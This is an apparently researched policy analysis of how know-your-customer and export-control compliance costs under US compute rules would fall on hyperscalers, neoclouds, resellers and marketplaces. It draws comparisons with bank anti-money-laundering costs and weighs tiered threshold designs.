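### Which of a bank's tasks carry over

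The duties resemble a bank's most closely when a customer opens an account, and least afterwards:

| Task | Bank | 2024 proposal | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | All customers | Foreign customers, after finding out who is foreign | Where the company has its headquarters |
| Trace ownership | People with 25 percent or control | People with 25 percent or control | The ultimate parent company |
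| Keep watch | Transactions | Large AI training runs | Computing power used, added up across linked sites |
| Deal with the government | Reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions | Annual certification and reports of AI training | Licence applications |

A cloud provider has no payments to screen, so it would avoid much of the work a bank does. In GAO's case studies, due diligence and the compliance programme together made up 47 percent of direct AML costs, or 64 percent if all spending on software and outside vendors is included. If these tasks cost a cloud provider as much as they cost a bank, its total would be roughly half to two-thirds of the bank's.

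Providers of AI computing also tend to have fewer and larger customers than a bank, and they already hold some of the data. They bill each customer for the chips it uses, so they can work out its TPP from the bill. This makes the limit in the remote-access rule much easier to apply than the 2024 proposal's reports on AI training, which depend on what the customer does with the chips.

It can be harder for a cloud provider than for a bank to find out who owns a customer and what the customer is doing, though. A bank can compare a restaurant's deposits with what restaurants usually take in, but a cloud provider that rents out 1,000 chips may see only that they are busy. It also has to trace companies through countries where ownership records are not public, and a mistake about one customer can put a whole data centre over the limit. Each check will probably cost more than a bank's, but there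 will be fewer of them.

### Would only a few rich companies have to pay?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks only on customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. Few providers can supply that much, and those that can have plenty of money and staff. Egan and Heim therefore expected the burden to be low and most cloud customers to notice no difference.

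The official figures support this argument if the rule is really that narrow. If 25 providers each paid the highest annual estimate, about $93,200, the total would be $2.3 million a year. Adding $1 million each for setup, the coalition member's estimate for a smaller company, would bring the average to less than $6 million a year over ten years, which is very little for an industry that spends billions of dollars on chips.

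The 2024 proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's. It set no minimum amount of computing power for identity checks, so a web host with a few servers would have had to write the same kind of programme as Amazon. The coalition's complaints about small companies are mostly about this choice, and they don't count against Egan and Heim's version.

The remote-access rule is closer to what Egan and Heim had in mind, because it has a minimum. An operator with 500 H200 chips in total can't reach 12,000,000 TPP, whoever its customers are, and so has little to investigate. But about 760 of these chips would reach it, which is a small number for a company that rents out chips and far fewer than developers use to train the most advanced models. The rule therefore reaches well beyond the few very large providers that Egan and Heim described, to smaller and newer companies that specialise in AI chips.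 It is less safe to assume that these companies are "well-resourced".

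## Would the same costs weigh more on neoclouds than on hyperscalers?

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They compete with the hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of revenue at a neocloud than at a hyperscaler, but the share would still be tiny at the biggest neoclouds. A cost of $2 million a year would be 0.04 percent of revenue at CoreWeave, whose 2025 revenue was roughly $5 billion, but 10 percent at a neocloud with revenue of $20 million.

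The cost of customer checks could therefore decide whether some small providers enter or leave the market. For larger neoclouds, delayed licences and lost customers are probably a bigger threat than the cost of the checks. No provider seems to have published what it spends on checking customers, so the figures below are scenarios rather than measurements.

### How unequal the market is

Amazon's cloud division had revenue of about $108 billion in 2024, and Google's had about $43 billion. Microsoft's Azure passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025. All three have grown since, so $100 billion is a fair round figure for a hyperscaler.

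CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and $5.13 billion in 2025 (Constellation Research, *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*, 2026). The company now expects $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026 (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

CoreWeave still loses money, mainly because of the interest on its debt. In the third quarter of 2026 it had operating income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, but its interest costs were $846 million and its net loss was $709 million. Its debt more than doubled in nine months, from about $21.4 billion to about $46.9 billion.

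CoreWeave also depends on a few customers. Two of them brought in about 65 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (*Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*, 2026). This dependence is likely to lessen, because no single customer made up more than 35 percent of contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent a year earlier (*2025 Annual Report*).

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is much smaller. It had revenue of $228 million in the last quarter of 2025 and expected $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion for 2026, according to Earnings Whispers. Converge Digest reported that in the third quarter of 2025 Nebius spent $955 million on chips, data centres and other investments and had $4.1 billion of long-term debt.

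Smaller providers include regional operators with perhaps a few hundred chips, and resellers that rent capacity from a larger provider and sell it on. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let chip owners rent out their chips by the hour and take a cut. Most of these businesses are private and publish no accounts, so their revenue, debt and profits are largely unknown. The Commerce Department found with its 2024 proposal that even their number is uncertain. CoreWeave, when it was still small in 2022, is one of the few such providers whose revenue is public.

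### Three scenarios for the fixed cost

The formula used earlier for banks, F/q + v, also works here, with revenue as q. The table shows only the fixed part, F/q:

| Fixed cost per year | Revenue of $20 million | $500 million | $5 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 1.25 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.00025 percent |
| $2 million | 10 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.002 percent |
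| $10 million | 50 percent | 2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.01 percent |

The lowest scenario, $250,000 a year, is the closest to an official estimate. The Commerce Department's highest annual figure for its 2024 proposal was about $93,000 per provider. One small company predicted a set-up cost of $1 million, which comes to about $133,000 a year when spread over ten years with interest, as in the department's method. Adding the two gives about $226,000. That total includes the cost of checking individual accounts, which isn't fixed, so $250,000 is more likely to be too high than too low for a simple provider under that proposal.

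The $2 million scenario is not based on an official estimate. At the department's hourly rates, $2 million would pay for about five operations managers and two lawyers working full time, with roughly $200,000 left for software.

The $10 million scenario is based on what banks spend. The two largest banks in GAO's study spent about $15 million and $21 million a year on AML, and a cloud provider would have perhaps half to two-thirds of a bank's compliance tasks. A provider with revenue of $20 million would close, or stop serving the customers that made such a programme necessary, long before it spent half its revenue on compliance.

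In GAO's study, AML took about 1.4 percentage points more of operating expenses at the smallest institutions than at the largest. For fixed costs to create the same gap between a provider and a hyperscaler with revenue of $100 billion, they would have to be about:

- $280,000 a year for a provider with revenue of $20 million
- $7 million for one with $500 million
- $74 million for one with $5 billion

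The first figure is close to the lowest scenario, so a small cloud provider could plausibly be as disadvantaged as a tiny credit union. The last figure is more than three times what any bank in GAO's study spent on AML, and checking the customers who rent its chips is unlikely to cost a neocloud that much.

Comparing these costs with revenue understates the burden, though, because most of this industry's revenue goes on chips, power and buildings. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave spent 8 percent of its revenue on general administration, which includes lawyers and accountants. A provider with revenue of $20 million that spent the same share would have an administrative budget of $1.6 million. Even the $250,000 programme would take about 16 percent of that budget, and the $2 million programme would exceed it.

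### Why the burden may be lighter than in banking

The two smallest credit unions in GAO's study needed a full AML programme even though each had operating expenses of under $1 million. It takes about 760 H200 chips to reach the limit in the November remote-access rule. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, they would cost about $30 million. They would bring in about $13.3 million a year if rented out continuously at $2 an hour each. The smallest operator that could exceed the limit with its own chips would be many times the size of those credit unions.

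Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expected little effect on competition for a similar reason. They proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who develop the most advanced AI and keep records on them. These duties would apply only to providers that can support AI on that scale, and only to customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider with even one such customer has revenue of at least about $10 million. But a programme costing $250,000 would take 2.5 percent of that revenue, and one costing $2 million would take 20 percent, so the effect would be small only if the programme were cheap. Heim and colleagues don't estimate its cost, and they acknowledge that the question needs a broader analysis.

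Neoclouds also have few customers relative to their revenue, so they have few customer files to keep. By early 2026, ten customers had each committed at least $1 billion to CoreWeave, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* (2026). At $4,500 per review, the highest figure in the survey of global banks, reviewing all ten would cost $45,000, against commitments of at least $10 billion. Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from committed contracts, so it doesn't have to review a new set of customers every month.

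Some of these customers are easy to check. Microsoft has been CoreWeave's largest customer and also rents from Nebius, and confirming where it has its headquarters would take far less than ten hours. It is harder to find out who uses the chips that Microsoft rents, which matters because the remote-access rule also covers computing power provided on someone else's behalf. Microsoft can answer that better than the neocloud can, so the neocloud might reasonably ask it for a written assurance.

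Providers can also pass on more of their costs while chips are scarce. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that prices for its newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago. When every chip is rented, a small provider with higher costs can stay in business because customers have nowhere cheaper to go. Small providers would lose this protection if supply caught up with demand.

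### Why it may be heavier

A provider with thin margins has little profit to cover a new cost. CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was 5.7 percent of revenue. At that margin, a provider with revenue of $500 million would earn about $28 million before interest. The $2 million programme would take 7 percent of that, and the $10 million one 35 percent. Amazon's cloud division had an operating profit of almost $40 billion in 2024, or about 37 percent of its revenue, so the $10 million programme would take 0.025 percent of its profit.

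At CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, though, borrowing costs matter far more than compliance costs. On its debt of $46.9 billion, a $10 million compliance programme costs as much as a 0.02 percentage point rise in the average interest rate. Yields on some of its bonds have recently topped 16 percent, according to Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). The company is planning a loan tied to customer contracts that would yield about 7 to 7.5 percent, roughly half the yield on its riskier bonds.

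Lenders who make loans of this kind have their own reason to care who the customers are. If a customer whose payments support a loan turns out to have a Chinese parent, the operator may need a licence to keep serving it and may not get one. So lenders may start to ask for customer checks whether or not a rule requires them. The rule would then add less to a heavily indebted provider's costs, but a provider that couldn't show its checks might pay more to borrow. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $1 billion loan is $2.5 million a year, more than the entire cost in the middle scenario.

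Delay could be the largest cost. Suppose a small operator has paid $30 million for 760 H200s and the supplier has to wait three months for a licence to ship them. The operator loses $3.3 million in rental income. If it borrowed the money at 12 percent, it also pays about $900,000 in interest on chips it can't use, compared with $375,000 for a company that borrows at 5 percent. If this is the operator's only cluster, it loses a quarter of a year's revenue. A hyperscaler waiting for the same shipment could put its customers on other machines.

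This is only an illustration. The remote-access rule has been in force for just over two weeks, so there is no record yet of how long its licences take. A careful buyer might also refuse to pay until the licence arrives, which would shift some of the loss to the supplier. Where a US headquarters exempts the buyer from a licence, as it does for chips sent to Malaysia or Brazil, CoreWeave would have the same advantage as Amazon, but Nebius would not.

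Hyperscalers have long had staff who deal with export controls, sanctions and the identity of business customers, because they sell many services in many countries. If a hyperscaler already pays for four-fifths of a $10 million programme for other reasons, a new rule adds $2 million to its costs, while a neocloud without such staff pays the full $10 million. Either amount is negligible for a hyperscaler with $100 billion in revenue, so its existing teams matter more for speed. Operators that were already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and a company that must first hire an export lawyer has much less time to prepare its application.

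Fast growth makes this harder. CoreWeave's revenue grew 120-fold between 2022 and 2024, and its administration did not keep up. It reported that in March 2026, a year after it went public, its internal controls over financial reporting still had material weaknesses, including too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations. It was hiring staff and using outside consultants to fix them. A company with revenue of $2 billion a quarter can therefore be short of the kind of staff that a bank of similar size would have built up over decades, though weaknesses in financial reporting don't show that its customer checks were poor.

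### Large neoclouds are more like regional banks

CoreWeave is like a regional bank, which can pay for a compliance department even though it is far smaller than JPMorgan. The same will be true of Nebius if it meets its forecast. At $3 billion in revenue, Nebius would spend 0.07 percent of it on the $2 million programme, far less than it would lose from a single delayed data centre.

The burden can fall quickly as a company grows. A $2 million programme would have taken 12.5 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, 0.1 percent in 2024 and about 0.015 percent in 2026. A rule requiring such a programme probably wouldn't have stopped CoreWeave at the start, because its investors and lenders were willing to cover a loss of $594 million in 2023, and another $2 million would hardly have deterred them.

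Whether a fixed cost keeps a new provider out therefore depends on its funding and expected growth. A company whose backers expect revenue to multiply can treat compliance as a minor start-up expense. A regional operator that expects revenue to stay at $20 million must pay for compliance out of its own earnings every year. Such operators are much more like community banks, and a fixed cost is most likely to push them out.

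### Resellers and marketplaces

The smallest businesses may have a different problem, which is that they have many customers who each spend very little. Compare two hypothetical companies whose customers each spend $10 million a year in total:

- A regional operator has ten customers who pay $1 million each. Tracing each one's parent company costs $1,965, the earlier estimate for a large customer, so the total is about $20,000, or 0.2 percent of revenue.
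- A marketplace has 5,000 customers who spend $2,000 each. It keeps a 20 percent commission, so its own revenue is $2 million. Checking every customer once at the official estimate of $39 costs $195,000, or almost 10 percent of a year's revenue.

Relative to revenue, the marketplace pays about 50 times as much as the other company, even before fixed costs. Because the difference is in variable cost, growth wouldn't remove it, but cheaper checks would. If an automated service verified identities for $2 each, the marketplace would pay only $10,000, although such a service may be unable to trace a foreign company's owners.

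The marketplace might lose more from customers who leave because they don't want to show identification. Each of its 5,000 customers brings it $400 a year in commission. If 10 percent left, it would lose $200,000 a year, slightly more than it would cost to check all 5,000 by hand. Some who left may be criminals, whom the 2024 proposal was meant to deter, but others may just dislike sending a passport photo to a company they've barely heard of.

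These costs would weigh on a reseller because its margin is small. Suppose it has revenue of $1 million a year and keeps $100,000 after paying its supplier. By the lowest official estimate, the recurring tasks would cost about $10,500 a year, more than a tenth of what it keeps. The reseller might save much of this by adopting its supplier's programme, as the 2024 proposal would have allowed.

The 2024 proposal would have required all these businesses to check their customers. The remote-access rule is unlikely to directly affect a reseller with a few dozen chips, although its supplier may pass on questions about who is using the chips.

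### What providers have said

Providers have published very little that would test these scenarios. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave told investors that it was still monitoring the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal. It warned that changes in export rules could delay its expansion abroad or reduce its sales, and that it couldn't be sure its compliance procedures were fully effective. It didn't estimate what customer checks cost now or would cost under the proposal. Companies list even unlikely risks in this part of a filing, so the warning is weak evidence that CoreWeave expects a serious burden.

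CoreWeave's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists two specific issues, energy and "export controls related to cloud services", but doesn't include the company's position on either. Lobbying is itself largely a fixed cost, and a regional operator would normally have to rely on a trade association.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the clearest statement about company size in its comments on the 2024 proposal. It argued that vague rules would lead companies with enough resources to collect more information than necessary, to be safe, while smaller ones would operate under "constant legal uncertainty". This is plausible, and it resembles the position of a community bank that has to guess what its examiner will accept. But the coalition was trying to get the proposal withdrawn, and this part of its argument includes no figures on small members' costs.

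At least one hyperscaler has been more supportive of such rules. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that data centres for the most advanced AI should need a licence, and that their operators should know who their customers are. The proposal alone doesn't show whether Microsoft supports such rules because it thinks they're needed or because it could bear the cost more easily than its competitors.

There seems to be no documented case of a neocloud, reseller or marketplace that closed, merged or stayed out of the market because of customer-identification costs. The 2024 proposal never took effect and the remote-access rule is new, so there has been little opportunity for such cases to occur. Any cases would also be hard to find, because small private companies rarely explain why they close.

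### A comparison with privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, offers some evidence from another digital market. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, so concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of all vendors' market shares, rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the others.

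By the end of 2018, about seven months later, the overall number of vendors in use and the overall concentration of the market had returned to their earlier levels. The changes lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators had examined most closely.

The study measured which vendors websites chose, not what the vendors spent, so it doesn't show that fixed compliance costs drove small vendors out. Websites can be liable for what their vendors do with visitors' data, so they may have dropped the less familiar ones to be safe. Similarly, a company that needs cloud chips for two years might avoid a small provider if it feared that a licensing problem would cut off its access, even if the provider could easily afford its customer checks.

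The timing would probably be different. A website can remove a vendor by deleting a few lines of code and add it back just as easily, whereas a large AI customer signs a contract that lasts years. CoreWeave's average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025. Customers would therefore leave small providers more slowly after a new rule, but those that left might not be free to return until the next decade.

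## How could rules for computing power be tiered?

The best threshold is probably the amount of computing power that one customer rents. A small provider would then have nobody to check unless it served a very large customer. An exemption based on the provider's own size would excuse it from checking even that customer. The North Dade case exposed this weakness in banking.

Customers can get around a limit on their use of computing power by splitting it between providers, and faster chips make any fixed limit easier to reach. No government has run a tiered scheme for cloud companies long enough to produce results, so most of the evidence on how these designs work comes from banks.

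### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same processor and more memory, so its TPP is the same. The limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule therefore equals the combined TPP of 758 of either chip.

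The result is similar for rival chips of the same class. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Even at 21,000 each, 572 chips would be needed to reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 does about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them are enough.

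### Two earlier limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and for small orders. Under the small-order exception, a company could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a licence, unless it or its ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Here is what the two official limits mean in chips:

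| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP | Chips in 26,900,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 | 1,700 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 330 | 750 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 200 | 450 |

The yearly limit applied to the total the chips' owner received from all exporters. The owner certified its own total, and exporters had to notify the Bureau of shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. The exception didn't cover purchases through distributors, so it might have excluded some of the smallest neoclouds.

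Nobody found out how well this worked, because the Bureau announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US allies had protested the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the earlier rule, including the small-order exception.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested a much higher limit, with customer checks beginning at the total computing power used to train a model such as GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million, and only a handful of models had used that much computing power at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A customer running 760 H100s at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would need about two years to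 do that many.

TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at one moment, while Egan and Heim's limit applies to the total the customer uses over time. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years never reaches 12,000,000 TPP but does more computing than GPT-4's training required. One that rents 5,000 for a week exceeds the TPP limit immediately but does only about 6 percent as much computing as GPT-4's training. A provider can calculate either figure from its billing records.

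### What the designs would cost two small neoclouds

Suppose a neocloud has 2,000 H200s and 23 customers. One customer rents 900 chips, two rent 300 each and 20 rent 25 each. A smaller neocloud has 500 chips and 20 customers who rent 25 each. If every chip earns $2 an hour all year, the larger company's revenue is about $35 million and the smaller company's is about $8.8 million.

Suppose also that a provider with any customers to check needs a compliance programme costing $250,000 a year, the lowest of the earlier scenarios, and that each full check costs $1,965. The first year's cost as a share of revenue would be:

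| Design | 2,000 chips | 500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No tiers, full checks on everyone | 0.8 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Exempt providers with revenue below $50 million | nothing | nothing |
| Check only customers above 12,000,000 TPP | 0.7 percent | nothing |
| Quick check on everyone, full check on two risky customers | 0.7 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Same duties, lighter supervision | just under 0.8 percent | just under 3.3 percent |
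| Shared checking, if it halves all costs | 0.4 percent | 1.7 percent |

Almost all of the cost is the programme itself, so the 2,000-chip company saves very little by checking one customer instead of 23. It would save much more from a cheaper programme. The 500-chip company gains most from a limit on customers' use because it then needs no programme.

A third company, a large provider with 200,000 H200s, might have 40 customers with 2,500 chips each, 150 with 300 each and 2,200 with 25 each. It would have 40 customers above 12,000,000 TPP, compared with one at the 2,000-chip company and none at the smallest. If all three companies replaced each H200 with a B300, the large provider would have 190 customers above that level, the 2,000-chip company would have three and the smallest would still have none. These customer lists are invented, because providers don't seem to publish how much each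 customer rents.

### Exempting small providers

A revenue limit is easy to apply, but it can leave very large customers unwatched. A provider with revenue just under $50 million could have about 2,850 H200s, enough for three customers to each use more than 12,000,000 TPP. Revenue also changes quickly in this industry. CoreWeave would have been exempt in 2022, when its revenue was $16 million. Two years later, its revenue was almost 40 times the limit.

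The lesson from North Dade is weaker if the exemption depends on chips. Far more money can pass through a credit union than it holds, but a provider can't rent out more chips than it has. If providers with fewer than 760 H200s were exempt, no customer could exceed the limit at any one of them, as long as the count included chips that a reseller rents from somebody else. This is an inference from the banking case, and neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor Egan and Heim's paper proposes it.

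The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception came closest to this design, but its limit applied to each year's deliveries, so a company that received the maximum three years in a row would have had about 5,100 H100s without needing a licence.

### Counting what each customer rents

A threshold based on each customer's use ties the number of checks to the provider's size. A provider with 2,000 H200s can have at most two customers above 12,000,000 TPP at any one time, and one with 200,000 can have at most 263. Each of these customers brings in at least $13.3 million a year, so a $1,965 check costs no more than 0.015 percent of that revenue, whatever the provider's size. The provider would still have to pay for its compliance programme.

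GAO's figures on cash reports support this design. Staff can tell whether a report is required from a number on the deposit slip, and each report cost the two smallest credit unions no more on average than the two largest banks. Banks needed more judgement to decide whether a transaction was suspicious, and the cost of doing so varied much more.

The design comes from Egan and Heim, and a version of it is now law in the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers both to "an entity" and to "companies", so it is not entirely clear whether the rule counts each customer separately. If it adds customers together, the 2,000-chip company can't safely ignore its smaller customers, because they rent 1,100 chips between them. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how chips are added up to be key issues for companies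 that comment on the rule.

Everyone below the limit goes unmonitored, including most of the hackers targeted by the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, because a hacker may need only a few ordinary servers. A company that trains models on its own chips would also escape, since it isn't a provider's customer. Heim and colleagues argue that providers' internal use should count, so that an AI company can't avoid the rules by running its own data centre.

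### Sorting customers by risk

A provider could instead do a quick check on everyone and a full one only on risky customers. In banking, compliance costs can depend more on the kind of customer than on the size of the bank. In GAO's study, one credit union with many money services businesses as customers spent more than five times as much on the same tasks as another of similar size. If checks were tiered by risk, providers with riskier customers would bear more of the cost, and a provider with only well-known local customers would have little to do after the quick check.

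The main difficulty is deciding who is risky. Egan and Heim list possible signs, such as unclear funding, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than leading models need. They want the government to define the high-risk profiles. Some signs are easy to check, such as whether a company is on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive certain exports. Others require judgement, and a small provider would have to guess how officials would interpret them, much as a community bank guesses what its examiner will accept. The banking evidence therefore suggests using lists and yes-or-no tests wherever possible, though this too is an inference.

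The remote-access rule already sorts customers by where they and their parent companies are headquartered. It also requires data centres to do "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. This due diligence sounds more like a bank's search for owners than the headquarters test does.

The rule also sorts by use, exempting "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To apply this exemption, a provider has to know what its customer is running. Heim and colleagues think providers can often tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. To learn more, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data. It may therefore have to accept a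 customer's word that 1,000 chips are being used for product recommendations, and would probably not notice if the customer switched some of them to training a language model.

### Supervising small providers more lightly

Lighter supervision does little for a small neocloud because the company still needs a full compliance programme. The OCC's reduced examinations do little for community banks for the same reason. Cloud companies may also have less supervision to lighten, since the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't visit them regularly the way bank examiners visit banks.

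No one monitors the quality of the checks. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty that year. A provider that expects no inspection may write a compliance programme and forget about it, so occasional checks on small companies would probably be worth their cost.

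The AI Diffusion Rule let companies install more computing power if they accepted supervision. A company that agreed to security conditions and passed what the Bureau called an "intensive application process" could have installed up to 633 million TPP in one country in early 2025, about 24 times the yearly small-order limit. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. The cost of applying is largely fixed, so such a rule would suit CoreWeave better than a regional operator.

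### Sharing the checks

Of the five designs, only shared services make the programme itself cheaper. If five neoclouds each trace the same customer's parent company, they spend a total of $9,825. A shared service could do it once for $1,965 and give all five the result. A public agency could also publish a model programme, as AUSTRAC did with its kits for small Australian firms. That recommendation is an inference from the Australian kits, which are too new to have been shown to work.

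Egan and Heim propose that computing providers share enough information to notice when a customer splits its use between them. They warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and they ask the government for guidance.

Banks have been able to share AML staff since at least 2018, but confidentiality and competition discourage it. A neocloud would be just as reluctant to tell a rival that a $13 million customer is looking for chips. A public agency or an independent company would therefore be a better place to keep the records.

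A shared service would identify customers but not show what they did with the chips. One mistake could also spread to every provider that relied on the result. Providers will repeat the checks and lose the saving if they stay liable for such mistakes, but they have little reason to question a doubtful answer if they aren't. A reasonable compromise would hold providers that relied on the service liable only if they had evidence that its answer was wrong, although no regulator has tried this for computing power.

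### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Reaching 12,000,000 TPP took 758 of the chips Nvidia launched in 2022, but only 200 of those it launched in 2025. Based on the speeds Nvidia announced in January 2026, its Rubin chips have a TPP of well over 100,000, so fewer than 120 would be enough. Inflation has similarly reduced the real value of the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, which dates from the 1970 act. But prices took more than 20 years to rise by the same factor as TPP per chip did between 2022 and 2025.

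A fixed limit therefore reaches smaller and smaller providers. Exceeding it would take 760 H200s, which would cost about $30 million, or 200 B300s, which would cost $12 million if each is $60,000 with its share of the servers and networking. A chip's TPP can also rise without the chip getting faster at everything. The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because it is faster on 4-bit numbers, but it is only about as fast on 8-bit ones.

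To keep the limit at about 760 of the newest chips, the Bureau would have to raise it to 45.6 million TPP for the B300, and again for Rubin. That would protect small providers, but it might defeat the purpose of the rule. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower limits over time. Egan and Heim agree, but add that better defences against misuse could justify a higher limit. To revise the limit regularly, the government must therefore decide what it is supposed to track.

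The AI Diffusion Rule would have raised the largest buyers' allowance per country eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau aimed to keep the allowance about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. It published the schedule in advance so that companies could plan, and promised to review later allowances each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It set no such schedule for the small-order exception.

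Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a system that could halt dangerous AI training, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly. They would lower the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less computing power. They note that the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full approval from Parliament. In the United States, the Bureau's November limit took effect the day it was published, so the Bureau can evidently act fast.

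Small providers would need some warning before the limit was lowered, though. The average CoreWeave contract now lasts five years, and a lower limit could apply to customers who were below the old one when they signed. A sensible rule might let increases in the limit take effect immediately and delay reductions by a year. This is an inference from the one-off costs that new rules impose on banks. The delay would also give customers a year to use computing power that the government had decided to monitor, before the monitoring began.

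### The case against tiers

Customers could spread their use across several providers to stay below the limit. A company that wanted 10,000 H200s would need at least 14 providers, each renting it no more than 757. Training one large model across several providers is slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But a customer that runs finished models or tests many small ones would lose little by splitting the work, and better methods of training across distant sites would make splitting easier.

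Egan and Heim compare this with the structuring of cash deposits. They propose that providers watch for one customer using several accounts and share information with each other. The banking experience suggests two additions. Congress could make deliberate splitting an offence, as it did for cash. Providers could also report rentals above a lower level to the government, which would add up each customer's rentals. If that level were 3,200,000 TPP, the AI Diffusion Rule's figure for notifying shipments, a customer would need 50 providers to get 10,000 H200s unnoticed. But more small providers would have to report, which would reduce the saving from the higher limit.

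Critics can also argue that companies will stop growing just below a limit, as some banks did after the Dodd-Frank Act. If the limit were $50 million in revenue, a provider that crossed it would have to add a programme costing $250,000. At CoreWeave's recent operating margin of 5.7 percent, the provider would need to grow revenue by another $4.4 million, or 9 percent, to earn that back. This would hardly matter to a fast-growing neocloud, but a regional operator might turn down a customer to stay below the limit.

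A limit on customers' use creates less of this problem if exceeding it leads only to a check costing $1,965. Under the remote-access rule, exceeding the limit can also require a licence, so a customer with a Chinese parent company has a strong reason to stop at 750 chips. The government may accept this, since the rule is meant to restrict these customers.

The best argument for uniform rules is that they are simple. Nobody has to count TPP, work out which data centres are linked or revise a number every year. Uniform identity checks would also reach hackers who rent a few servers, whom a limit designed for AI would miss. The drawback is that the 500-chip company spends 3.3 percent of its revenue checking customers who rent 25 chips each.

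A two-step rule would keep some of the simplicity. Every provider would record each customer's name and headquarters, and trace owners and parent companies only for customers above the limit. This suggestion is again an inference from banks' experience that simple, mechanical duties are the easiest for small institutions to bear. At the official estimate of $39 per account, the first step would cost the 500-chip company $780, but the cost could be much higher for a provider that has to rebuild its sign-up system.
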